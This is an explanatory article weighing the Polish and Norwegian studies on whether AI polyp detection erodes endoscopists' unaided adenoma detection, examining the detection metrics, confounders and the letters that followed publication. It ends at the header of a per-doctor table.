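# Does AI erode doctors' diagnostic skills? The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies and the wider evidence

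## Colonoscopy, AI that marks polyps, and what losing a skill means

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a flexible camera to find and remove growths that could turn into cancer. Many endoscopists now use computer-aided detection (CADe), AI that analyses the video live and marks possible growths on the screen. Two groups have studied whether working with CADe makes endoscopists worse at finding growths when the AI is off, and their results differ. In Poland, a group led by Marcin Romańczyk reported in 2025 that experienced doctors had found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before AI came to their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting change in unaided detection among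 13 endoscopists.

Two press articles from November 2026 left out the Norwegian trial, which was by then five months old. In *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens*, published in the Danish newspaper B.T., Christensen (2026) reported that Christine Nellemann, who chairs Denmark's Council on Ethics, had warned in another newspaper, Berlingske, that doctors may lose skills as AI spreads and that patients' safety may suffer. Christensen supported the warning with only the Polish figures, though she added that they do not settle whether AI caused the fall. B.T. ran the article under a line saying that doctors had overlooked cancer, but the Polish group had counted precancerous growths. Nine days earlier, in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) described for Newsweek how health executives disagree about the danger, but she cited neither study.

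### What the endoscopist is looking for

Before the examination, the patient takes laxatives to empty the bowel. The endoscopist guides the camera to the cecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins, then does most of the searching while slowly withdrawing it. Withdrawal should take at least six minutes under international guidelines, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

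Polyps are growths on the bowel lining, and many are harmless. An adenoma is a benign polyp that can turn into cancer, typically over five to ten years, so an endoscopist can usually remove it through the instrument used to find it, long before a cancer would have formed. Cross, Robbins and colleagues (2022), in *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening*, followed participants in a British trial of sigmoidoscopy, a shorter examination of the lower bowel, for a median of 17 years. Where endoscopists had found adenomas in more people, fewer people later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

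Zhang and colleagues estimate that endoscopists also miss 10 to 20% of adenomas. Cancer appears after a colonoscopy in roughly one patient per 1,000 each year, and most of these cases probably result from something the doctor missed.

Two doctors can examine the same bowel and report different findings, because either may miss an adenoma. The adenoma may never come into view because it sits behind a fold or under residue, or because the doctor withdrew the camera too fast. In a Chinese multicentre study that Zhang and colleagues cite, 80% of withdrawals took less than six minutes. A doctor can also fail to recognise an adenoma that is in full view on the screen, especially when tired or distracted, since many adenomas are small, flat and close in colour to the surrounding lining.

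### How doctors measure detection

In an ordinary examination nobody knows how many adenomas the patient had, so nobody can work out what share the doctor missed. Endoscopists instead use the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Calculating the ADR requires laboratory results, because only a pathologist can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma. Norway's national endoscopy registry, Gastronet, therefore uses a substitute called PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The doctor judges the size by eye, comparing the polyp with the forceps or the wire snare.

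Take an invented doctor and 100 colonoscopies:

| What the doctor finds | Patients | Counts towards ADR | Counts towards PDR-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma of 5 mm or more | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Adenomas, but no polyp of 5 mm or more | 10 | Yes | No |
| No adenoma, but another polyp of 5 mm or more | 6 | No | Yes |
| No adenoma and no polyp of 5 mm or more | 64 | No | No |

Her ADR is 30% and her PDR-5 is 26%. Each patient counts once, whether they have one adenoma or four. If she starts to miss the tiny adenomas in five of the ten patients who have nothing larger, her ADR drops to 25% and her PDR-5 stays the same. If she starts to judge 4 mm polyps as 5 mm, her PDR-5 rises even though she has found nothing new. Pedersen and colleagues accept that PDR-5 is less well validated than ADR, but they argue that larger polyps are more relevant and that PDR-5, unlike ADR, includes serrated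 lesions, another type of polyp that can lead to cancer.

An ADR of 28.4% means that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Many of the other patients will have had none to find. Neither figure is the share of growths that a doctor catches, although Christensen's wording suggests otherwise. The Polish fall can be stated as six percentage points or as about a fifth of the starting rate, hence the "about 20% worse" in Michigan Public's (2025) account.

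Both measures depend on the patients as well as the doctor. Case mix, the make-up of the patients by age, sex and reason for referral, changes how many growths there are to find. Across the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, endoscopists found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 56.4% of patients under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 16.0% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. A clinic that starts seeing more patients with inflammatory bowel disease will record a lower rate even if its doctors are as good as before.

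### What a point of ADR is worth

ADR matters because it predicts patients' risk of cancer. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* cites a finding from the Polish screening programme that patients whose endoscopist had an ADR below 11% developed cancer between scheduled examinations at about 11 times the rate of patients whose endoscopist reached 20% or more. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.37 to 87.01. Endoscopists with low ADRs therefore very probably leave their patients at higher risk, but the estimate of how much higher is very imprecise.

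In 2014, Corley and colleagues studied records from Kaiser, a large health-care provider in northern California. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* reports that they found each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy and 5% fewer deaths from them. If the same relationship holds when ADR falls, and the effect compounds, a doctor whose ADR drops from 30% to 24% would have patients with about a 20% higher risk of cancer. At a baseline of one cancer per 1,000 patients a year, that is one extra cancer a year for every 5,000 patients.

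This calculation is rough because doctors with a high ADR may also protect patients in other ways, such as by removing polyps more completely. The Czech review cites more relevant evidence that when endoscopists raise their ADR, fewer of their patients later develop cancer or die of it. That evidence is about rises in ADR rather than falls, and a fall made up mostly of missed tiny adenomas would probably do less harm than the rule implies.

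It is less certain whether the benefit levels off at higher ADRs. European guidelines set a minimum ADR of 25% and American ones 35%. In *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (JAMA, 2025), Pilonis and colleagues noted that nobody knew whether doctors already above the recommended minimum protect their patients further by improving. The Kaiser group's later data suggest that they do. The same 3% rule held in a period when rates were generally higher, and the protection kept growing above an ADR of 40%. The answer affects how much harm a loss of skill would do. If the benefit levels off, a fall from 45% to 39% might do little harm, whereas a fall from 28% to 22% takes a doctor below the European minimum.

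Guideline minimums and much of the cancer evidence concern screening patients without symptoms, but the Polish and Norwegian studies also included other patients. This matters less than it might seem. *All Exam ADR Performs Similarly to Screening ADR* (Anderson, 2025) summarises New Hampshire registry data in which an ADR calculated from all types of examination predicted later cancer about as well as one from screening alone.

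### What CADe does on the screen

The Norwegian doctors used a commercial system called GI Genius in the typical way. The endoscopist switches the software on after reaching the cecum. As she withdraws the camera, the software analyses the picture and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, sometimes with a sound. She looks at the spot and decides whether it is a polyp or a false alarm, such as a bubble or a fold. If it is a polyp, she decides whether to remove it. CADe does not identify the type of polyp. Separate software, called computer-aided diagnosis, does that, but the Norwegian doctors did not have it. Pedersen and colleagues note that some endoscopists find the sound disturbing, and false alarms can tire doctors.

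Zhang and colleagues liken CADe to a permanent second observer. The comparison is fair, with the qualification that CADe analyses only what the doctor brings into view. It does not steer the camera, rinse the bowel or look behind folds. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, doctors with low detection rates had an ADR of 20% with CADe and 19.3% without it, while doctors with high rates had an ADR of 45.8% with it and 39.2% without it. This suggests that CADe adds little for a doctor who does not inspect the bowel carefully. But each group consisted of two endoscopists, and even the larger difference could be due to chance.

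When no box appears on the screen, the lining may be healthy, an adenoma may have stayed out of the camera's view, or the software may have failed to detect one that was in view. The doctor can tell which only by looking for herself.

### Deskilling and its neighbours

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had. For example, an endoscopist may have deskilled if she found adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients before her clinic bought CADe and now, with the system off, finds them in 24 of every 100 comparable patients.

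A trainee who has worked with AI's boxes on the screen since his first day has no earlier skill to lose, but he may never learn to spot a flat adenoma on his own. Doctors writing in JAMA warned of this "never-skilling" in October 2026, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). In Tanner's article, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, recalls a similar fear that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says the fear faded because the newer techniques came to handle many of those complications too. That is a reasonable argument for letting some skills go, but only once the technology is dependable and always available.

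A before-and-after comparison cannot detect never-skilling because trainees have no earlier performance to compare against, so researchers have to compare people who trained differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists in Poland and concluded that training with CADe had improved their later colonoscopies. This is the opposite of never-skilling, but six doctors are too few to settle the question.

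Automation bias is a separate problem from losing a skill. It occurs while the AI is on, and a doctor who errs in this way may still perform well with it off. The doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from the AI, or assumes that nothing is there because the AI marked nothing. For example, an endoscopist may pass over a flat adenoma that the AI failed to mark, in a spot she would have inspected had she been working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) lists automation bias and the loss of unassisted skill as separate risks, and cites experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

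A change in effort is the hardest of these to distinguish from deskilling. An endoscopist used to the AI's boxes may withdraw faster or check behind fewer folds on days without them, yet still recognise every adenoma she brings into view. Such small differences could matter a good deal. Lui and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that each extra minute of clear view during withdrawal was associated with 49% higher odds of finding an adenoma.

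*Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* points out that ADR reflects both how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining and how well she recognises what is there, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Romańczyk told the Polish Press Agency, in remarks published by Science in Poland, that his group does not know whether doctors see less without AI or carry out the examination differently. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma was missed, but it matters to the clinic. Reminding doctors to inspect carefully and timing their examinations might restore effort, while a doctor who no longer recognises flat adenomas needs practice.

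### Why the test has to be unaided

Results with the AI running are a poor measure of deskilling, because the software catches much of what the doctor misses. Suppose 100 adenomas appear on screen, the doctor alone would detect 80 of them, the software alone would detect 90, and their misses are unrelated. The software would miss a tenth of the 20 that the doctor misses, so together they would miss only two. If the doctor's own count then fell to 60, together they would miss four. Her skill would have fallen by a quarter, but the clinic's results would have fallen only from 98 to 96. The loss would show only when the system broke down or she moved to a hospital without one.

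For years researchers mostly measured how well doctors perform with CADe compared with doctors who lack it. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) called the Polish study the first to assess how exposure to CADe affects doctors' performance when they work without it. Sánchez concludes more generally that researchers should measure doctors' performance directly, both with AI and without it.

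A sound comparison also needs many similar patients before and after. Researchers usually report the result as an odds ratio, the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. For the endoscopist who went from 30 patients in 100 to 24, the odds fell from 30:70 to 24:76, an odds ratio of 0.74. With only 100 colonoscopies in each period, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 1.38, which is compatible with either a steep decline or an improvement. With 1,000 in each period, the interval narrows to between 0.60 and 0.90, and chance alone becomes an unlikely explanation.

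## The Polish study of unaided detection before and after AI

The Polish study covered 1,443 unaided colonoscopies at four clinics, 795 from roughly the three months before CADe was introduced and 648 from the three months after. That sample is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the fall of six percentage points. It is much less certain that the two groups of patients were alike, or that AI was the only thing that changed between the two periods.

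### How the comparison worked

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) is based on records from clinics in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. All four were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Each began using ENDO-AID, a CADe system from Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the processor switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so doctors could not reserve AI for the patients they thought needed it.

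ACCEPT enrols people who come for screening. The deskilling study looked at other patients at the same clinics, who came for a diagnostic colonoscopy because of symptoms, an earlier finding or a positive stool test. Whether they had AI also depended on the date. The researchers took the diagnostic colonoscopies from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, excluded the 734 that used AI, and compared the unaided ones from before AI arrived with the unaided ones from after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after AI arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. They also excluded patients with inflammatory bowel disease, previous bowel surgery or a known growth.

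Nineteen endoscopists worked in both phases, 16 physicians and three surgeons. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years.

The study was set within a randomised trial, but its comparison of unaided detection before and after AI was not randomised. Assigning AI by date should make the aided and unaided patients in the second phase similar to each other. But the test for deskilling compares patients seen before AI was introduced, such as those in October, with patients seen afterwards, such as those in January, and the assignment does not make these groups similar. Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the article leaves unclear whether all the unaided patients in the second phase had been randomly assigned.

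### What fell and what stayed level

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, an ADR of 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found one in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for the patient's sex, age (60 or older versus younger), and alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss. The odds ratio for the period after AI was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). This would lower a starting ADR of 28.4% to about 21.5%, a slightly larger fall than before adjustment.

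The statistical model allowed each doctor a different usual level of detection, but it appears to have assumed that AI shifted all of them by the same amount. If some doctors changed a lot and others hardly at all, the published interval is too narrow, because the estimate depends on a sample of only 19 doctors as well as on the 1,443 patients.

Several other measures did not change significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference of 0.11 with an interval from -0.01 to 0.24. This is in the same direction as the change in ADR, but the interval just includes zero. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. This counts slightly against deskilling, because the average should have fallen too if doctors had become more likely to miss any given adenoma, whereas a higher share of patients without adenomas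 would have left it unchanged. But the interval for the change extends about 0.35 in each direction, easily wide enough to include a fall of the expected size.

Doctors found 62 advanced adenomas, which are large or look more dangerous under the microscope, per 1,000 colonoscopies before AI and 63 after. At face value, detection fell only for less advanced growths, which are also the easiest to overlook. But the interval is also wide here, about 30 per 1,000 either way, so the study can't rule out a loss of nearly half the advanced adenomas.

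The doctors found cancer in six of the 795 patients before AI and in eight of the 648 after, too few cases for the small rise to mean anything. Still, it doesn't match news reports that doctors had become worse at detecting cancer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Eroded Doctors' Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025) refers to cancer in its headline, though its text correctly begins with precancerous growths. The Daily Beast's *Study Warns AI Damaged Doctors Ability to Detect Cancer* reported that this ability had dropped by 20 percent, and a Fox News caption said AI made doctors "worse at spotting the cancer themselves". The 20 percent is the relative fall in ADR. Nobody re-examined the patients for missed cancers, so the study has no count of them. If the fall is real, the harm would come years later, when some of the overlooked adenomas had grown into cancers.

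In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, a set of comments gathered for journalists, the computer scientist Allan Tucker misread the paper as indicating that AI still finds more cancers overall. The paper does not report how many cancers doctors found when using AI.

### Which clinics and doctors changed

The fall in unaided detection varied widely between clinics. Budzyń and colleagues give each clinic's rate before AI and its total for both phases, so the rate after AI can be found by subtraction.

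| Clinic | ADR before AI | ADR after AI | Change in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | -8.4 (-17.4 to 0.6) |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | -0.8 (-10.3 to 8.7) |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | -12.1 (-21.4 to -2.8) |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | -3.8 (-11.9 to 4.2) |

Only Centre 3's interval excludes zero (the published version lacks the minus sign on its upper end). Without that clinic, the overall fall shrinks to 4.5 points, with an interval from -9.5 to 0.6. But four clinics with the same underlying fall of six points could easily have produced a spread this wide by chance, so the table is poor evidence that AI affected some clinics and not others.

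ADR fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinics with a low ADR may have had less room to fall, or that the high ADRs may have regressed to the mean, which happens whenever a measurement depends partly on luck. A clinic with the highest ADR in one quarter probably had some good luck, such as unusually many patients with easily visible adenomas. Such luck does not usually repeat, so the clinic's next ADR tends to be lower even if its doctors work as before.

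Regression to the mean explains less of the decline than it first appears to. Clinics that started unusually low should tend to rise, but both low starters fell. It can help explain why Centre 3 fell more than Centre 2, but it cannot easily explain the six-point fall in the four clinics' combined rate, unless that rate happened to be unusually high by chance in the first phase. The clinics' starting rates also differed by far more than chance would produce in samples of about 200 patients, so most of the gap between them was probably real. On a rough calculation, chance in sampling accounts for about two points of Centre 3's twelve-point fall.

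The difference between male and female doctors is more striking. The 14 men's detection rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop of 2.9 points that could be chance (confidence interval -8.0 to 2.3). The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, a drop of 15.1 points (-24.1 to -6.0). The women did 27% of the examinations in the second phase, but their patients account for about two thirds of the overall fall in detections, so the headline result depends heavily on a few doctors. These figures don't justify concluding that AI affects women more, because there were only five women, they started far above their colleagues, and this was one of many subgroups that the researchers examined.

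Most of the endoscopists had a lower ADR after AI, while four had a higher one. The four increases don't show that those doctors were unaffected, because the average doctor contributed only 42 unaided examinations before AI and 34 after. With so few, a doctor whose true ADR had fallen by six points would still appear to improve about a quarter of the time. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance in a sample that small. He still called the result "certainly a signal".

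In the same article, Budzyń and Romańczyk argued that a fall across several clinics and most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". This consistency counts against explanations local to one clinic, such as a new manager or a broken instrument, but it does not rule out a cause that reached all four clinics at once, as one did that winter.

### Poland stops screening

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the clinics introduced AI, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. Budzyń and colleagues report that this freed capacity for diagnostic examinations and let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first phase to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. They list this as a potential confounder but don't address it further.

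Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to the Science Media Centre that workload might explain the result, since doctors with fuller schedules have less time and tire more. But the 1,382 examinations are all diagnostic, and the clinics had just stopped doing screening ones. Kancelaria Sejmu's *Pełny zapis przebiegu posiedzenia Komisji Zdrowia* (2022), the record of a session in the Polish parliament, quotes a health ministry official as saying that about 136 centres had done almost 100,000 screening colonoscopies in 2021. That averages about 180 per centre each quarter, so four average centres would have lost some 735 screening examinations in three months. The clinics gained 587 diagnostic ones, plus up to about 400 more if one includes the first 100 that the researchers left out at each clinic. The doctors may therefore have been no busier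 than before, but the article does not give their total workload, which would settle the point.

The four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the 795 examinations before AI. Clinics in four different towns would hardly match so closely by coincidence, and the figures suggest a target of about 200 each. Budzyń and colleagues describe the sample as all eligible diagnostic colonoscopies and mention no target. If they did stop near 200, the clinics were busier before AI than the study implies, the near-doubling is partly an artefact, and it matters how they chose which examinations to include.

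A change in the mix of patients is a more serious alternative explanation than fatigue. People who have waited a long time for a colonoscopy often have less urgent complaints, and they may have fewer adenomas. Suppose the second phase included the same number and kind of patients as the first, plus 587 newcomers, who made up 42% of the phase. If the newcomers' ADR was about 14%, the overall ADR would have dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% without any doctor getting worse at finding adenomas. That 14% is close to the 14.8% that the doctors recorded in patients under 60, but the newcomers cannot all have been young, because the age of the patients barely changed. They would have had to be at low risk for some other reason.

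The suspension could also have had the opposite effect. The same official stressed that colonoscopy remained available by ordinary referral, so some people in their fifties and sixties who would have gone for screening may have come as diagnostic patients instead. Even with AI on, the doctors' ADR in the second phase was only 25.3%, below their unaided rate in the autumn, which is further evidence for a change in patients.

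### Age, sex and the reason for referral

The recorded differences were small and partly offset each other. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the ADR, but the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should raise it. In *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection*, based on about 20,000 screening and surveillance patients, each year of age added about 2% to the odds of finding an adenoma, and being male added 73%. On those figures, the three-year drop in age would lower the Polish clinics' ADR by a little over one percentage point, and the extra men would offset most of that.

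Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, so their model treated a 61-year-old the same as an 85-year-old. This is crude given how much the ADR varied with age, from 14.8% below the dividing line to 35.6% above it. If the patients in the older group were younger in the second phase than in the first, the resulting fall in ADR would be wrongly attributed to AI. The published quartiles suggest that little of this happened. A quarter of patients were over 70 in both phases, and the main change was among younger patients, with the lower quartile falling from 46 to 44. Few patients of that age have adenomas, so age alone is unlikely to account for more than a small part of the fall.

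The group also argues that the decline is more notable because sedation, which should have increased detection, rose from 77.1% to 81.9% of patients. In *The Impact of Sedation on Adenoma Detection Rate and Cecal Intubation Rate*, sedated patients did have about 45% higher odds of an adenoma being found. But in the Polish clinics, the ADR was 25.9% with sedation and 25.1% without, so the rise in sedation gives the argument little support.

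The largest gap in the records is the reason for referral, which was missing for 35.1% of patients before AI and 39.8% after. The researchers' model compared alarm symptoms with everything else, including unknown reasons, so it could not detect a shift from, for example, follow-up of earlier polyps to mild digestive complaints. The recorded reasons changed only modestly between the phases. (The article reports a p value of 0.0090 for this difference, but recalculating it from the article's counts gives about 0.09.) ADR fell in all five referral groups, by between 4.2 and 20.8 percentage points, although none of these falls was statistically significant on its own. This makes a change in the groups' proportions a less likely explanation, but does not rule out a change within the groups, particularly the "unknown" group. Zhou similarly concluded that some confounding probably remains after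 the adjustment.

When the researchers split patients by both age and sex, the ADR fell by 6.7 points in women under 60, by 8.1 in women of 60 and over, and by 8.0 in men under 60. In men of 60 and over it rose by 1.6 points, with a wide margin of error. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decrease was stronger in certain groups, "such as women under 60", but that group had the smallest of the three falls. It was the only group whose confidence interval excluded zero, which depends partly on the number of patients in each group and not just on the size of the fall.

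### Three months and no comparison group

Every clinic in the study adopted AI, so the researchers cannot separate its effect from anything else that differed between autumn and winter. If they had included a fifth clinic that had lost its screening programme but had not bought the software, they could have subtracted its change from the others'. Without that comparison, Sánchez treats the finding as a signal and lists time trends, case mix and season among the other possible explanations. Osmani adds the reorganisation of daily work that tends to accompany new technology.

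Budzyń and colleagues answer that they kept the window short on purpose, and that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much on their own in a few months. That is a reasonable answer about gradual drift, but it complicates their own conclusion. If these doctors' skills are that stable, it is surprising that a few months with a new tool cut their detection by a fifth. Osmani asked whether people with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill so quickly, or whether they had changed their habits in a way that hurt their detection when the AI was off.

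The amount of exposure makes his second suggestion more plausible. AI was on for only 734 of the 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second phase, although the article calls the exposure "continuous". That is about 39 per doctor, not counting the familiarisation period and any screening work. Doctors did the rest without AI, so nobody had the chance to get out of practice. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely did so by making doctors less attentive or less thorough on the days without it. The group assumes something similar, that people who come to rely on a decision aid are less motivated and less focused without one, and cites an eye-tracking experiment as support. It reports no test of whether detection kept falling as a doctor's experience with AI grew, a pattern that would have strengthened the case considerably.

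The doctors also knew whether the AI was on. In a trial testing whether AI helps, some may have seen the unaided days as the inferior option and made less effort on them. That would be a real drop in performance, but it might disappear outside a trial. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of blinding could have introduced unforeseen biases.

The Polish researchers did not record withdrawal time, and they acknowledge this gap without resolving it. Estimates of how much it could matter differ widely. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* compared 107 endoscopists and found that each extra minute of inspection was associated with an ADR about 1.5 percentage points higher. At that rate, the Polish doctors would have had to cut four minutes from each examination to lose six points. That is hard to believe, since the median inspection in the 107-endoscopist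 study took 6.6 minutes. But Lui and colleagues found 49% higher odds of detection for each extra minute of clear view, which implies that losing one minute would reduce the odds by about a third, almost exactly the drop in the Polish study.

Even if the doctors did speed up, AI might not be the cause. They might have hurried because they had grown used to the software's help, or because the clinic was working through its waiting list. To tell which, the clinics would need timings from both phases, for aided and unaided examinations.

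The result may not generalize, partly because the clinics used only one AI system. The researchers reply that the system performs much like its competitors and that people tend to over-rely on machines in general. Zhou points out that the overall unaided ADR of 25.7% is below the American target of 35%, so the finding may not apply to doctors who start with a much higher rate.

### The letters and the group's reply

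In December 2025 the journal printed letters about the study, together with a reply from Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori. The letter writers were mostly interested in what such a loss would mean. The reply doesn't address any points about the screening suspension or the patient mix.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, argue that deskilling is an incomplete description. They propose "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining, including the blind spots, or on judging which growths matter. In their view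 this is harmless as long as hospitals make sure doctors keep enough unaided ability for the days when the AI fails.

The idea is plausible, since CADe can only mark what the doctor brings into view. But the letter's claim that the Polish group has shown reallocation already happening goes too far, because reallocation requires a gain that offsets the loss. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how much of the lining the doctors exposed or how well they classified what they found, and no outcome in the study clearly improved. Even if the doctors had become better at something else, that would be little comfort to a patient examined without AI.

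Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, raised the issue of serrated lesions. The Polish study left sessile serrated lesions out of its ADR because the large studies linking ADR to later cancer had done the same. These lesions look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and a Dutch study has linked doctors' detection of them to their patients' risk of cancer after colonoscopy. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who work with AI end up looking for its markings instead of polyps, which would be most harmful for lesions the software misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss could be greater for serrated lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort. Their study has no data on this, so the 22.4% could either understate or overstate the problem.

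A third correspondent, Kyle Lam, drew attention to less experienced endoscopists. The study cannot show how AI affects them, because all 19 of its doctors were highly experienced. The study team agreed that the question matters for training but replied that there is too little evidence, including their own, to answer it.

The reply is more cautious than the group's first statements. In August 2025 Budzyń and Romańczyk told an interviewer that the drop pointed to a real change in behaviour. In December they and Mori called the work "hypothesis-generating" and wrote that the field needed high-quality clinical studies to find out whether the effect was real. They asked for trials designed with careful attention to control conditions and changes over time, neither of which a comparison of one autumn with one winter could address.

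## The Norwegian trial before, during and after AI

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Unaided detection did not differ significantly between the first and last phases for either the experienced or the inexperienced doctors. This makes a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely among the experienced doctors, though the data don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker than it looks, because both their patients and each doctor's share of the work changed between the phases.

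### Three phases in a fixed order

The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 at three outpatient clinics in Bergen: Haukeland University Hospital, the smaller Haraldsplass Deaconess Hospital, and Kanalspesialistene, a busy private practice. Seven of the 13 doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before joining, and the researchers classed them as inexperienced. The other six had done more than 1,000. Because even the least experienced doctors were past the beginner's stage, the trial cannot show whether someone who trains with AI from the first day acquires the skill.

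Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in every phase. In the AI phase, the experienced doctors averaged 181 each and the inexperienced ones 93. The doctors moved through the phases at different speeds. On average, examinations in the last phase took place 11.8 months after the doctor's first examination in the trial for the experienced group and 23.8 months after it for the inexperienced group. The doctors therefore changed phases on different dates, whereas in Poland all four clinics introduced AI within three weeks of one another. The staggered dates make it less likely that an outside event, such as the suspension of a screening programme, would be mistaken for an effect of AI.

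The researchers left out patients who came through Norway's screening programme after a positive stool test. Not all the clinics saw such patients, and doctors find far more adenomas in screening colonoscopies than in others, so a change in the number of these patients could have distorted the comparison. The researchers did include patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish group had excluded.

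Pedersen and colleagues predicted that PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, would rise in both groups while the AI was on and stay higher after its removal. The trial's public registry entry, Haraldsplass Deaconess Hospital's *Improving Polyp Detection Rate by Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2022), lists a lasting improvement as one of two primary outcomes and does not mention a loss of skill. The hospital posted the entry more than four months after the trial started but more than three years before the Polish results came out, so the Norwegian group did not set out to rebut them. One of its members, Yuichi Mori, also co-wrote the Polish study, according to the author list in UCSF's *Editor's Pick*.

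The group was looking for a gain, so it did not specify in advance the smallest fall it would need to rule out before calling AI harmless. This limits what anyone can conclude from the result.

### Who gained while the AI was on

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI | OR, with AI versus before (95% CI) | OR, after AI versus before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
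| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

All seven inexperienced doctors had a higher PDR-5 with AI than before it. They also had almost a year more practice by then, which could have produced the rise on its own. But if each of them had kept up the rate they reached with AI, they would have found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about 205 of the 476 patients in the last phase, and they found polyps that size in only 173. Practice cannot easily explain why the gain shrank after the AI was removed, so the AI probably did help them while they used it.

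The experienced doctors did not measurably improve. The upper limit of their interval, 1.12, corresponds to a PDR-5 of about 30.6%, so the trial rules out the five-point improvement the researchers had planned for. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may already have been seeing what the software marked, or may have been less enthusiastic about it and used it less effectively.

The second possibility matters for deskilling because a doctor who pays little attention to the boxes is unlikely to become dependent on them. If the experienced group paid them little attention, their stable detection is weaker evidence about doctors who rely on the software.

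Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving CADe to trainees and early-career doctors first, but other research does not clearly support that order. AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* describes a Danish study in which detection rose by more than 12% with AI among experienced endoscopists but did not improve significantly among inexperienced ones.

### Thirteen doctors, six falls and five rises

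The article gives every doctor's results, which few studies of this kind do. The numbering below is only for reference.

| Doctor | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Change, before to after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
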